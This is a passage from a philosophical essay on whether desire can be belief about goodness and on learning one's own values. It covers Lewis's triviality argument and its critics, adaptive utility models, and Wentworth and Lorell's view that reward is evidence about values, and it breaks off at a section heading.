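If A is purely factual and A° is purely evaluative, learning A or any other purely factual proposition cannot change the probability of A°. The independence that Lewis showed to be unstable is now stable, because the agent never receives evidence that mixes facts with values, like the file in the archive. Bradley and List think Invariance is no longer plausible when she does receive such evidence, so in their view Lewis's argument is valid only where one of its premises is false.

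This construction is consistent, but it gives up most of what made the thesis attractive. The friend's recommendation, a grimace, a change of heart and a year spent teaching adults to read are all facts. If factual and evaluative states are independent, each of these is equally probable whether or not the programme is good. No ordinary observation could then turn the agent's prior over what is good into a different posterior. Her desires would match her beliefs about goodness because neither could change in response to experience.

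Bradley and List offer the construction to show that the thesis does not have to lead to contradiction. They do not claim that facts and values can always be separated like this. But learning what is good from what happens depends on the correlations between facts and values that the construction excludes.

### Letting "good" change its meaning

Lewis assumed that A° is the same proposition before and after the agent learns something. Hájek and Pettit reject this assumption. If "good" is indexical, its meaning depends on the state of mind of the person using it, as the meaning of "here" depends on where the speaker is. The agent's beliefs and the meaning of "good" can then change together in a way that keeps V(A) equal to P(A°). Hájek and Pettit show that all the negative results depend on holding A° fixed.

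Lewis had anticipated this and thought it was too easy. If an agent has a desire of strength 0.7, we can probably find some proposition to which she gives probability 0.7, but that proposition need not have anything to do with goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that some well-known theories of ethics already give "good" or "right" a shifting meaning. On the subjectivism that G. E. Moore discussed, someone who calls a thing good expresses the belief that she approves of it. Many consequentialists think the right act is the one with the most expected goodness by the agent's own probabilities, so which act is right for her can change when her probabilities do.

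One difficulty with the subjectivist version is that two people who seem to disagree about whether something is good would each be describing their own attitudes, so both could be correct. Hájek and Pettit reply that if people assume they have similar minds, a difference in their attitudes is a sign that one of them has made a mistake, so they still have something to discuss.

A more serious difficulty for learning about value is that Bayes' rule relates the old and new probabilities of one hypothesis. Suppose that "good" meant one thing when the donor entered the archive and another when she left. Conditioning updates her probability for the old proposition, but as Hájek and Pettit acknowledge, that probability can no longer be identified with her desire. Her desire still equals her probability for "good", but this is now the probability of a different proposition, so her earlier probability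 is not its prior.

Bradley and Stefánsson also let the content of value propositions vary, but less radically. When an agent learns something, the desirabilities of worlds shift relative to the neutral point, so a world that was "good to degree 5" may become "good to degree 2". Similarly, the same temperature can be five degrees above the average for one month and two degrees above the average for another. The ranking of worlds can therefore stay fixed while the agent's probabilities and the degrees of goodness assigned to worlds change. Bradley and Stefánsson use this view to reconcile Broome's formula with the failure of Invariance. They also use it to defend a version of the original thesis with many degrees of goodness, on which V(A) is the sum, over all degrees i, of i times the probability that A is good to degree i.

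This smaller shift does not prevent the agent from learning. She can describe her hypotheses in terms of the fixed ranking and the differences between worlds, condition as usual, and then move the zero point.

### Changing the decision theory or the rule for updating

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest three replies for the anti-Humean. She could adopt causal decision theory, claim that Lewis refutes the thesis only for agents far more idealised than any person, or deny that decision theory can express her view at all. The second reply would mean that the contradiction doesn't arise for ordinary people, but it does little to help someone who thinks that an ideally rational agent would want whatever she believed to be good. Taking the third means giving up on using Bayes' rule to explain changes in desire.

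The causal escape is more promising. In causal decision theory, the value of an act is

U(A) = Σ Pᴬ(w) × u(w), summed over worlds w

where u(w) is the value of a world and Pᴬ(w) is the probability that w would be the case if the agent were to bring about A. This can differ from the probability of w given that she does A. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the closed box alone or take it together with a box containing $1,000. Say she thinks the closed box is as likely to be full as empty. Her choice cannot change what is in it, so taking both is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000 to her. If she learns that she will take both boxes, she should conclude that the predictor probably expected it. With a 1% chance that the box is full, taking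 both is now worth only $11,000. Learning A has changed the value of A, so Invariance fails and Lewis's proof does not go through.

Williams shows that the anti-Humean gains little from this. He replaces learning A with supposing that A were the case, and supposing the same thing twice has no further effect. If an agent with probabilities Pᴬ is also rational, the thesis requires Pᴬ(A°) = P(A°), which is Lewis's independence condition in causal form. Williams derives a contradiction from it by considering agents who know a lot about how the world works. Someone who knows all the objective chances should suppose A by using the chances given A. Someone who is certain how everything she cares about depends on her acts should use P(w | A). In both cases a version of Lewis's argument applies, with "A or A°" as the information that produces the contradiction. So the thesis would hold only until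 the agent found out enough about causes.

One version of causal decision theory does avoid this problem. In that version, Pᴬ(B) is the probability of the conditional "if A were true, B would be true". Let G be the proposition that things go well, and read "A is good" as "if A were true, G would be true". Supposing A twice is the same as supposing it once, so Pᴬ(A is good) always equals P(A is good).

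Williams rejects this version because following it would lead to bad choices. Suppose a person can refuse to play a game and receive one sweet, or flip a coin a great many times and receive two sweets, unless every flip lands heads, in which case she goes to hell. On some theories of conditionals, it is simply true that if she flipped the coins they would not all land heads. An agent who used those conditionals would give hell no weight and play for the extra sweet, whereas one who used the chances would refuse, because even a tiny chance of hell outweighs a sweet. Williams accepts that the objection relies on particular theories of conditionals, but he doubts that any others would avoid similar problems. In any case, Bradley and Stefánsson's example of Ann and Bob counts equally against the causal form of the simple thesis, since saving both friends still has about twice the value of saving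 one.

Williams himself would object to a different part of Lewis's argument. Bayesians hold that an agent who learns E should condition on E, but it doesn't follow that she could learn every proposition on its own. Perhaps nobody could learn only "A or A°". This objection is hard to maintain in general, because the archive example is a fairly ordinary way of learning almost exactly that. An anti-Humean who wants to rule out such cases has to explain which updates are impossible and why, without just listing the ones that cause trouble for the thesis.

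### Whether "A is good" is an ordinary proposition

Campbell accepts Invariance and still thinks Lewis's argument is unsound. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially good for H to be true and not good for H to be false, so on the thesis V(H) = 1 and V(not H) = 0. The value of a certainty is then 1 × P(H) + 0 × P(not H) = P(H). But averaging over A and its negation must give the same value, so

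P(H) = V(A) × P(A) + V(not A) × P(not A)

If the agent becomes certain of A, the last term disappears, and given Invariance, this leaves P(H | A) = V(A). The thesis also requires V(A) = P(A°), so P(A°) = P(H | A).

According to Campbell, an agent's confidence that A is good is therefore really a probability conditional on A, so learning A can't change it. Lewis treated "funded" and "good" as overlapping regions that can grow or shrink separately, and Campbell thinks this assumes from the start that the thesis is false.

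Campbell discusses a problem with this. In earlier work on conditionals, Lewis argued that no single proposition can have a probability that always equals a conditional probability. The proof for this case is short. If the agent learned H, P(H | A) would be 1, so P(A°) would be 1 too. If she learned that H is false, both would be 0. Averaging over the two cases gives P(A°) = P(H). But P(A°) also equals P(H | A), so A makes no difference to the probability of H. The same is true of every A compatible with both H and its negation, so she would be indifferent among all of them.

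Campbell answers that this would be a different argument from the one Lewis gave, and that philosophers dispute the earlier results. Both points are fair, but the thesis is still false for fixed propositions if it implies that P(A°) = P(H | A) and no fixed proposition could satisfy that equation for an agent who learns by conditioning and still prefers some things to others. An anti-Humean can say that "A is good" does not express a fixed proposition, as Hájek and Pettit do, or she can drop A° and use P(H | A) directly, which is again a form of the view that desire is expected goodness.

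### Evidence about what is good

The donor can use Broome's formula to learn about value. Suppose she knows what each programme would achieve but not how good the results would be. On one hypothesis, Life, the extra years have a goodness of 10 and the reading has a goodness of 4. On the other, Literacy, the extra years have a goodness of 4 and the reading has a goodness of 8. She gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5, so the expected goodness of the long-life programme is 7 and that of the reading programme is 6.

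Her friend, who knows no more than she does about the programmes, tells her to choose reading. She thinks he would say this with probability 0.6 if Literacy is true and 0.2 if Life is true. Her posterior for Literacy is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The long-life programme now has expected goodness 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5, and the reading programme has 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 7. Her preference has changed from the long-life programme to the reading programme, although she already understood both outcomes completely.

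The donor's preference has changed while all the ordinary facts stayed fixed, as the lunch guest's did when he came to enjoy being outdoors. Conditioning can produce her change but not his, because the possible worlds she considers differ in what is good as well as in what happens. Lewis's theorem is no objection, because her desires are expectations and need not equal her probability for any one proposition.

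A Humean can redescribe the example by saying that the donor's basic desire was always for whatever is good, and that her desires about reading and long life were derived from it. The values of her complete worlds have not changed, since a world in which people learn to read and Literacy is true is still worth 8 to her. This account is consistent, and the mathematics cannot refute it. But it does not describe most donors well, because people who want adults to learn to read usually want it for the sake of those adults and not as a means of increasing goodness. A Humean who gives this account also concedes that evidence can change nearly everything that people would ordinarily call their basic desires.

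The harder problem for the anti-Humean is to say what makes Life or Literacy true. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that an agent can have beliefs about value even if all the propositions she believes are false. Following Graham Oddie, they add that these propositions might all be indeterminate. If so, she could still apply Bayes' rule, but she would not learn anything by doing so.

The likelihoods are also in doubt. The donor could check her friend's weather forecasts against the weather to learn how often he is right, but she can check his moral judgements only against other moral judgements, including her own. Her figures of 0.6 and 0.2 therefore depend on an assumption about how people come to know what is good, and someone who made a different assumption could take the same recommendation as evidence for Life.

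Both problems are easier if "good" means what would satisfy her. There may well be a fact about whether she would be happier teaching or running a business, and her reactions to each would be evidence about it. Some economists and decision theorists treat tastes as unknown quantities that a person can learn about by trying things.

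## The view that one's tastes are unknown quantities to be learned

In 1975 the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed treating a person's utility function like any other unknown. The person starts with a prior over what they might like, tries things, and updates by Bayes' rule. Cyert and DeGroot called this adaptive utility, and wrote in *Adaptive Utility* (1987) that standard decision theory makes no provision for this kind of learning. Yet people often seem unsure what they will like. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, asks why companies would give away free samples if customers already knew exactly how much they would like a new product.

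### The model

Let θ stand for a person's tastes, and let u(x | θ) be the utility of x to her if her tastes are θ. She doesn't know θ, but she has a prior P(θ) over the possibilities. At this stage x is worth the average of its possible utilities:

ū(x) = Σ P(θ) × u(x | θ), summed over the possible tastes θ

She then consumes something, d, and has a reaction to it, z. Her posterior is

P(θ | z, d) = P(z | θ, d) × P(θ) / P(z | d)

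P(z | θ, d) is the likelihood of that reaction. She replaces the prior with the posterior in the average, which gives her a new ū to choose by.

A person's tastes stay the same, and only her beliefs about them change. Houlding calls θ her "state of mind" and assumes that she cannot choose it, just as nobody can decide to prefer apples to bananas. Stigler and Becker also assumed fixed tastes, but they explained new behaviour by new skills. On this view, her behaviour changes because she has learned what she liked all along.

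The model has a component for each of the four requirements. The hypotheses are the values of θ, and if the person has a stable taste, it makes one of them true. The likelihood gives the probability of each reaction for a given taste. The model has to assume the common scale.

The likelihood can take several forms. One bite of a banana might show her whether she likes bananas, or it might mislead her because the banana was under-ripe and she has never had a ripe one to compare it with. Cyert and DeGroot also suggested that a person may notice only whether something was better or worse than she expected. If a new dish could be worth 0, 3 or 8 to her with equal probability, she would expect 3.67, and a disappointment would rule out only the 8.

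### Trying an unfamiliar meal

Suppose a familiar meal is worth 5 to a diner. An unfamiliar one is worth either 8 or 0, each with probability 0.5, and she will learn which by eating it. If she has only one meal to choose, the unfamiliar one has an expected value of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4, so she should choose the familiar one.

Now suppose she has two meals to choose. Two familiar meals are worth 10. If she tries the unfamiliar one first, she can have it again if she likes it and go back to the familiar one if she doesn't. This plan is worth

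0.5 × (8 + 8) + 0.5 × (0 + 5) = 10.5

so she should try it. The first meal costs her 1 on average compared with the familiar one, but it raises the expected value of the second meal from 5 to 6.5. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot 1987) describes this kind of exploration as an investment that pays off in information. The investment has to come early. If she had the familiar meal first and the unfamiliar one second, she would expect only 5 + 4 = 9, because she would learn what she liked when there was nothing left to choose.

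With more meals ahead of her, she should experiment even when she is fairly sure that she will be disappointed. If she gives probability p to liking the unfamiliar meal and has n meals to choose, trying it first is better than never trying it when

n > 5(1 − p) / 3p

With p = 0.1 the unfamiliar meal has an expected value of only 0.8, but she should still try it if she has more than 15 meals to come. Houlding proves a similar result for someone who has eaten many apples but never a banana. If there is any chance that she prefers bananas, she should try one, provided she has enough lunches to come.

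A noisy reaction makes the experiment less attractive. Say that 8 and 0 are now averages over many servings, and that a single serving leaves her with a good or a bad impression. If she really likes the dish, the impression is good with probability 0.8. If she doesn't, it is good with probability 0.2, perhaps because she was unusually hungry. After a good impression, her posterior for liking the dish is

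(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

and another serving has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. After a bad impression the posterior is 0.2 and another serving is worth 1.6, so she goes back to the familiar meal. With two meals to choose, trying the unfamiliar one first is now worth 4 + 0.5 × 6.4 + 0.5 × 5 = 9.7, which is less than 10. She should stay with what she knows.

With three meals, the experiment is again worthwhile. After a good first impression, she has a second serving, worth 6.4. With probability 0.68 she gets another good impression, raising her posterior to 0.94 and the value of a third serving to 7.53. Otherwise the two impressions cancel out, the dish's expected value returns to 4, and she has the familiar meal. The second and third meals are therefore worth 6.4 + 0.68 × 7.53 + 0.32 × 5 = 13.12 after a good first impression, and 10 after a bad one. The plan is worth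 4 + 0.5 × 13.12 + 0.5 × 10 = 15.56, compared with 15 for three familiar meals.

This calculation already has several branches, and the number grows quickly with more meals, dishes and possible tastes. Houlding considers this growth the main obstacle to using adaptive utility in practice. Houlding, Coolen and Bolger look for utility functions that seem realistic and keep problems like this solvable in *A conjugate class of utility functions for sequential decision problems* (2015).

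### When there is nothing left to learn

In the one-meal case, the woman behaves exactly like someone who knows that the unfamiliar meal is worth 4 to her. This is true in general. Suppose an option leads to each outcome x with probability p(x), whatever her tastes are. Its expected utility, averaged over her possible tastes, is

Σ P(θ) × [Σ p(x) × u(x | θ)] = Σ p(x) × [Σ P(θ) × u(x | θ)] = Σ p(x) × ū(x)

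where each sum runs over the tastes or the outcomes. The right-hand side is the ordinary expected utility of someone who has the utility function ū and no doubts about it. If she will never learn any more about her tastes, nobody could tell from her choices whether she was uncertain about them or simply had average tastes.

Houlding shows that someone who accepts the standard axioms of expected utility theory should maximise this average, ū, and that ū is unique up to changes of zero point and unit. The proof applies the axioms twice, first to ordinary outcomes with her tastes held fixed, and then to pairs of an outcome and a taste. She must therefore be able to compare eating a banana as a banana-lover with eating an apple as someone who can't stand bananas, although nobody could offer her that choice.

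The derivation assumes that her tastes are independent of what happens. This matters in one of Houlding's examples, where a woman can go to a shop that sells only chocolate cake or to one that sells either carrot cake or sponge cake, depending on the day. She doesn't know whether she prefers carrot or sponge. Suppose the one she prefers is worth 8, the other 0, and chocolate cake 5. If the second shop picks its cake at random, a visit there is worth 4 and she should have the chocolate cake. But if the owner is good at judging what his customers will like, a visit could be worth nearly 8. It would then be a mistake to treat carrot and sponge as each worth 4, even though she makes only one choice and can't use anything she learns.

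Uncertainty about tastes can also reduce the value of learning ordinary facts. Someone choosing between two closed bags, one with an apple and the other with a banana, would benefit from looking inside if she knew which fruit she preferred. If she thinks she is equally likely to prefer either, and that her preference would be equally strong in both cases, looking is worth nothing to her. Houlding shows that reducing uncertainty about tastes doesn't always make looking more valuable. Looking also becomes less valuable as she grows more certain that she likes both fruits equally.

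*Adaptive utility and trial aversion* (Houlding and Coolen, 2011) introduces a counterpart to risk aversion called trial aversion, a reluctance to choose things whose value depends on an unknown taste. In an example from the thesis, a person choosing between an apple and a banana doesn't know which of three equally likely tastes she has: she may prefer apples (taste 1), be indifferent (taste 2) or prefer bananas (taste 3). An apple is worth 1. If a banana would be worth 0.31, 1 or 1.41 respectively, its average value is about 0.9, so she should take the apple because she could lose more by choosing the banana than she could gain. Her average taste is 2, the number for indifference, but that average has little meaning here because the numbering of tastes is arbitrary.

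### Keeping options open

Houlding thinks Cyert and DeGroot were wrong to claim that a person's first choice should take account of what she will learn about her tastes even if she will learn the same thing whatever she chooses. Suppose a colleague will bring the unfamiliar dish to work tomorrow morning, and the woman will taste it there whatever she eats tonight. Eating the familiar meal tonight and then whichever she turns out to prefer is worth 5 + 6.5 = 11.5, while starting with the unfamiliar meal is worth 4 + 6.5 = 10.5. So, as Houlding says, she should choose tonight's meal as if she were going to learn nothing.

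His objection works only if tonight's choice does not affect tomorrow's options. Suppose the familiar restaurant sells a voucher for two dinners with dessert, which makes each dinner worth 5.5 but commits her for both nights. Without the colleague's dish, she should buy the voucher, since 11 is more than the 10.5 she could expect from trying the unfamiliar meal herself. If the colleague's dish is coming, she should refuse the voucher, because staying free to choose is worth 11.5. Cyert and DeGroot therefore seem to have been right that the prospect of learning her tastes changes what she should do tonight, even though what she learns does not depend on tonight's choice.

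Houlding works through a case in which commitment matters. A manager has a machine that works half the time, and she can replace it permanently at any of three dates, at a cost that falls with time. She doesn't know how much the breakdowns will bother her. If she were certain they would bother her exactly as much as she expects, she would replace the machine at once, for a total loss of 1.5. Since she is uncertain, she does better to keep it for one period and see whether the breakdowns bother her more than she expected, which reduces her expected loss to about 1.4.

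Economists had studied the value of staying free to choose before anyone spoke of adaptive utility. In *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1964), Tjalling Koopmans proposed that we think of an early decision as a choice between sets of later options. If a person knows exactly what she will want, a set is worth no more to her than its best member. If she doesn't know yet, but will know by the time she has to pick, a set M is worth

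V(M) = Σ P(θ) × [the highest u(x | θ) for any x in M], summed over tastes θ

By this formula, a restaurant that serves only the familiar meal is worth 5, one that serves only the unfamiliar meal is worth 4, and one that serves both is worth 6.5. Her willingness to pay more for a menu with both meals shows that she is unsure what she will want, which no single choice between the two meals could show.

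In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), David Kreps proved that, when the number of possible dishes is finite, a person's preferences among menus fit this picture if they meet two conditions. First, adding dishes never makes a menu worse. Second, if adding certain dishes to a menu does not improve it, adding them to a longer version of that menu does not improve that either. Such a person behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes and expected to know them before she ordered.

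A dieter who prefers a menu without desserts violates the first of these conditions. Even for people who meet both, Kreps's theorem does not determine how probable each taste is, because halving a taste's probability and doubling its utilities does not change the value of any menu. The theorem also does not distinguish a woman who will discover a taste she already has from one whose taste will depend on her mood that evening, because both have reason to want the longer menu, even though only the first can learn about her taste now.

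### Learning about oneself or about the product

Houlding reports a study by Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane of laundry detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. Erdem and Keane compared a model in which shoppers buy whatever looks best at the time with one in which they sometimes try a brand because of what they might learn from it. The second model fitted the purchases slightly better, which is some evidence that people make choices to gain information, as they should according to the theory.

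But these shoppers were uncertain about how well each brand cleaned, which is a fact about the detergent, so their uncertainty is compatible with Hume's view. Houlding also wants to allow for people who know every relevant fact about a product and are still unsure how much they would like it. This is compatible too, because Hume's view allows people to learn about their own desires. Adaptive utility adds facts about oneself to the evidence that can change derived desires. The most basic desire of the woman who ends up ordering the unfamiliar meal every week may have been to enjoy her dinner.

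The theory explains less than Cyert and DeGroot hoped. They thought it could account for the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people's answers do not fit any single utility function. Houlding replies that someone who answers two such questions in a row has experienced nothing in between that could tell her about her tastes. He also doubts their suggestion that fads come from consumers revising their beliefs about what they like. People who stop wearing flared trousers have usually changed their tastes, rather than discovered that they never liked them, and the model cannot represent that change because θ is fixed.

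### Tesfatsion's "Bayes' theorem" for utility

Other rules change the utilities directly, without a prior over tastes. Tesfatsion (1976), in *"Bayes' Theorem" for Utility*, proposed one for people who face the same decision again and again and find it easier to say what each result is worth than how likely it is. Her example is a trader who has to keep ordering a perishable good without knowing the demand. Each possible order, a, starts with a score U(a), which is its expected utility. After each period, the trader observes the demand w, works out what every order would have earned, and adds this to the scores:

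new score of a = u(w | a) + old score of a

Say a baker pays £1 for each loaf, sells it for £3, and can order 10 or 20. Demand will be either 10 or 20 loaves, and at first she gives 20 a probability of 0.25. Ordering 10 always earns her £20. Ordering 20 earns her £40 if demand is high and £10 if it is low, so the expected profit is 0.25 × £40 + 0.75 × £10 = £17.50.

| | Score for ordering 10 | Score for ordering 20 |
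|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 17.5 |
| After a day of high demand | 40 | 57.5 |
| After a day of low demand | 60 | 67.5 |
| After another day of low demand | 80 | 77.5 |

She orders 10 loaves on the first day, 20 on the next two, and then 10 again, without ever revising a probability.

The resemblance to Bayes' rule appears when we replace each score by its exponential. Adding scores then becomes multiplying, so that

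exp(new score) = exp(u(w | a)) × exp(old score)

and the utility of the observed demand takes the place of the likelihood. We can even divide the results by their total so that they add up to 1. But they aren't probabilities that an order is the right one. If the baker counted in pence, every exponent would be a hundred times larger and nearly all of the total would go to the leading order, although her evidence would be the same.

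The rule works because it implicitly estimates probabilities. If demand was high on a third of the days, each order's total earnings divided by the number of days equal its expected profit when the probability of high demand is one third. Tesfatsion proves that the rule's choices eventually do about as well as those of someone who updates everything, provided that the utilities stabilize, the other person's probabilities approach the observed frequencies, and demand does not depend on what the baker orders. If a rival watched her orders and made demand low whenever she ordered 20 and high whenever she ordered 10, she could keep switching between the two forever.

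So despite its name, the rule updates derived desires, not basic ones. The baker's scores for the two orders are derived desires, and they change because of what she has observed about demand. A pound is worth as much to her at the end as at the beginning.

### A change of taste that makes up for a mistaken belief

In *Coping with Complexity* (1984), Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod described an agent whose utility function really does change. A factory manager divides a fixed amount of labour between production and maintenance. She believes that assigning x units to production yields an output of −x² + bx, and she estimates b from each month's results. But unknown to her, someone is stealing from the factory, so output is really −x² + bx + c, where c is negative.

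Suppose that b is 100 and c is −800. Output would be highest at x = 50, where it is 1,700. The thefts are the same whatever she does, so they are no reason to assign less labour to production. But her model has no term for them, so she attributes the loss to b and estimates b too low. If she starts at x = 20 and each month chooses the x that is best according to her latest estimate, she ends up at x = 40. There she estimates b at 80 and expects an output of −1,600 + 3,200 = 1,600, which is exactly what she gets, so she has no reason to suspect a mistake.

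Cohen and Axelrod then let her care about production work for its own sake. Her utility is output plus w × x, where w starts at zero and changes after each month by

[(x now − x last month) / x now] × [(actual output − expected output) / x now]

After moving labour into production, she comes to like production work more if the results are better than she expected and less if they are disappointing. Suppose she again starts at x = 20 and at first thinks b is 50. Her w rises to about 6, she settles at about x = 44, and output is about 1,663. She still underestimates b, but her new liking for production work makes up for more than half of the lost output.

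Cohen and Axelrod judge the manager by output, which is the right test because any added fondness for production would count as a gain by her new utility function. Changing what she wants leaves her better off by the standard she began with. She would do even better if she discovered the thefts. Two months are enough to find both b and c, since with outputs of 800 at x = 20 and 1,300 at x = 30, the only solution is b = 100 and c = −800. But conditioning can't lead her to a hypothesis she has never considered.

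The change of taste therefore helps her because her model of the world is wrong, she cannot correct it, and the surprises happen to shift her taste in the direction that offsets the error. Without the thefts, her first month's results would give her the correct b, no surprises would follow, and w would stay at zero. But if w rose above about 33, she would assign more than 60 units to production and get less than the 1,600 she had before. Cohen and Axelrod found that the changing manager did better from a wide range of starting points, though this depended on how large the thefts were compared with the labour she first assigned to production.

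Her change of taste is not a Bayesian update. A good month was no more likely if production work is worth wanting for its own sake than if it isn't, so the good month was not evidence that it is.

Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022), in *Adaptive Cardinal Utility*, give another reason why it might be useful for utility to change with experience. They assume that people have a limited capacity to make fine distinctions, and describe a simple mechanism that adjusts a person's utility to the rewards she meets until she makes as few errors as possible. Someone who usually chooses among good meals would become better at telling good ones from very good ones. The mechanism also produces a "hedonic treadmill", in which people get used to better things and enjoy them less. If tastes work like this, a dish that once delighted the woman might please her less after a year of good dinners, and she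 would be wrong to conclude that she had never liked it much.

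## Whether there are fixed values for feelings to be evidence about

Adaptive utility assumes that a person already has the tastes she is learning about. The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell apply a similar idea to everything a person values, and leave open whether the assumption is true. Wentworth and Lorell (2024) argue in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* that people have a best guess about their own values and revise it as they would any other belief. The evidence is reward, which the post uses loosely to mean the brain signals that people feel as enjoyment, disgust and so on.

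A person's values, in this sense, differ from her rewards, her stated preferences and the preferences her choices suggest, because any of these can mislead her about what she values. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, also thinks that identifying someone's values with the rewards or expected values her brain represents would be incomplete.

A Humean can accept Wentworth and Lorell's proposal, since only a person's beliefs about her values change, but the proposal requires that there be a fact about what she values.

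### Explaining away a feeling

Wentworth and Lorell's example is escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. A man eats some without knowing what they are, enjoys them and concludes that he values them. When someone tells him what they are, he pictures squirming larvae, feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of how much he values the dish. Someone else then says that escamoles are healthy. He already believes that he values health, so he raises his estimate without any new feeling. Finally, he considers that he recoils automatically from putting insects in his mouth and might well have felt disgusted even if he had nothing against escamoles, so he reverses part of the reduction.

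Statisticians call this "explaining away". Lorell compares it to finding a wet pavement when either rain or a sprinkler could have wet it. Hearing that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely, because the sprinkler already explains the water.

The post gives no numbers, so suppose the man starts with a probability of 0.2 that eating escamoles goes against his values and, independently, 0.5 that he has an automatic aversion to insects. Either cause alone would disgust him with probability 0.8, both together would do so with probability 0.96, and without either he would feel no disgust. If escamoles go against his values, the chance of disgust is 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.88. If they don't, it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. After the disgust, his probability that they go against his values is

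(0.2 × 0.88) / (0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.35

When he becomes certain that he has the aversion, it falls to

(0.2 × 0.96) / (0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.23

The disgust is now only weak evidence about his values. But the calculation treats the aversion and his values as separate causes, and he had to decide to separate them before he could start.

### Whether people reason like this

Wentworth and Lorell's main evidence is how people talk. People say they thought they wanted something until they tried it, or that they spent years pursuing a goal that was really someone else's idea. In both cases, they are describing a mistaken belief about a value. But people also say they used to care deeply about something and no longer do, and there they are describing a change in the value itself.

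Young children seem to understand that others can be wrong about what they will like. In *Beliefs about desires* (2015), Jara-Ettinger, Lydic and colleagues tested 80 four- and five-year-olds at a children's museum. In the first of four experiments, each child met two puppets and saw pictures of two unfamiliar fruits, rambutans and African cucumbers. One puppet knew what both fruits tasted like, and the other had never seen them. Both puppets chose the same fruit and took a bite, then one said "Yum!" and the other said "Yuck!" The child had to work out which puppet had said which. A child who thought that people always choose what they like would have had to guess.

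| What the child heard | What the child had to work out | Children who gave the expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| One puppet knew the fruits; one puppet said "Yum!" and one said "Yuck!" | Which puppet said which | 16 of 16 |
| One puppet knew the fruits; one puppet changed its mind after a bite | Which puppet changed its mind | 15 of 16 |
| Anne said "Yum!" and Sally said "Yuck!" | Which puppet had not known the taste | 12 of 16, and 12 of 16 in a repeat |
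| Anne kept eating and Sally asked for the other fruit | Which puppet had not known the taste | 13 of 16 |

If all 16 children were guessing, at least 12 would be right about 4% of the time, so the third experiment would be weak evidence without the repeat. The children may also have found the first experiment easy because they could match one good thing (knowledge) with another (a nice taste). The second experiment avoids this, since changing one's mind is neither good nor bad.

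Jara-Ettinger and colleagues conclude that children understand that people can be uncertain about their own desires. I think the experiments support a slightly weaker claim. The inexperienced puppet didn't know what the fruit tasted like, so a child could have attributed its bad choice to ignorance of the fruit. The children may also have expected a newcomer to enjoy trying both fruits, which would explain the answers about switching. The researchers also leave open whether children think a puppet's liking is fixed but not yet discovered, or varies, for example with hunger.

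An agent could also respond to reward without having any beliefs about its values. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a planner that starts with no desires, together with a simple process that edits its desires. If the planner desires something to degree 10 and the reward turns out to be −5, the process lowers the desire. On this account, reward causes the planner's desires, and the planner never treats reward as evidence about them.

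Such an agent would even show something like explaining away. If it already expects a bad reward from having insects in its mouth, the disgust is no surprise, so it doesn't lower the agent's desire for escamoles. But the man in the example revised his estimate later, while sitting and thinking, with no new reward. A process that only reacts to surprises as they happen could not do that, so Wentworth and Lorell's account has some advantage for people who reflect on their feelings.

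### Learning about the food or about oneself

One reader of the post objected that someone who tries a thing and finds it disappointing has learned about the thing, not about his values. On this view, if the man likes escamoles, he has learned what they are like to eat. The reader said that asking whether the man had always liked them is like asking whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it.

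This is right about the law student whose summer job taught her what lawyers do, but it does not explain why two people can eat from the same plate and disagree, as the two puppets did. If the food was the same, the difference must lie in the people. Before the man ate any escamoles, his tongue and brain already disposed him to enjoy them in most ordinary circumstances. That disposition is a fact about him, and his enjoyment of a mouthful is evidence of it.

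But being disposed to like something is not the same as wanting it. Otherwise everyone would already want every dish that would please them, including dishes nobody has invented. So the man can learn from the mouthful what would satisfy him, which is enough for adaptive utility, without learning about a desire he already had.

### Values that change

The same reader thought that a teenager who gives up a youthful ideal has usually changed his values rather than discovered that he never held the ideal. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew describes a person who doesn't want children now but would endorse having them if he became a parent. If his values would change in this way, his happiness as a parent would be poor evidence about what he values today.

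*Intuitive supergoal uncertainty* lists more than ten things that the feeling of being uncertain about one's fundamental goals might be, including discovering a goal, expecting a goal to change, and having preferences too inconsistent to fit any single goal. We can't tell from the feeling alone which of these is happening.

Wentworth and Lorell answer by comparing values to an apple in a computer-generated video. No such apple exists, but a viewer can still find a scratch on it and predict that a shiny spot will be there later. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, the follow-up to their post, they replace the apple with an invented object called a squirgle, and say it is "a thing" to the extent that we can describe the images more briefly as views of one object. In the same way, they argue, a person's values are real to the extent that we can describe her rewards compactly as the product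 of one consistent valuation. They accept that people's rewards might not fit such a description, in which case the sceptic would be right.

Wentworth and Lorell use the comparison to distinguish discovering values from changing them. If the apple on the screen turns into a different apple, the apple has changed, but if the viewer notices a scratch and finds it in earlier images too, only her beliefs have changed. Pregnancy and ageing can alter which things feel rewarding, so Wentworth and Lorell count their effects as changes in values. But someone who thinks he values power, and then feels unexpectedly squeamish about stepping on others to get it, may realise that he would have felt squeamish all along and had been wrong about his values.

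This seems to me a good account of the difference, but it is harder to apply to a life than to a video. While the viewer can replay the earlier images, the man who wanted power cannot go back and find out how he would have felt at twenty about hurting people, and his present feelings may influence what he now says about it.

The answer also depends on how broadly we describe the values. Rats that dislike salt come to like it when they are short of it. We could say that their values changed, or that they always valued keeping their bodies in balance. Wentworth and Lorell prefer the more compact description, which here is probably the second. Stigler and Becker made a similar choice, which let them explain new behaviour without assuming new tastes.

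### Which feelings count as errors

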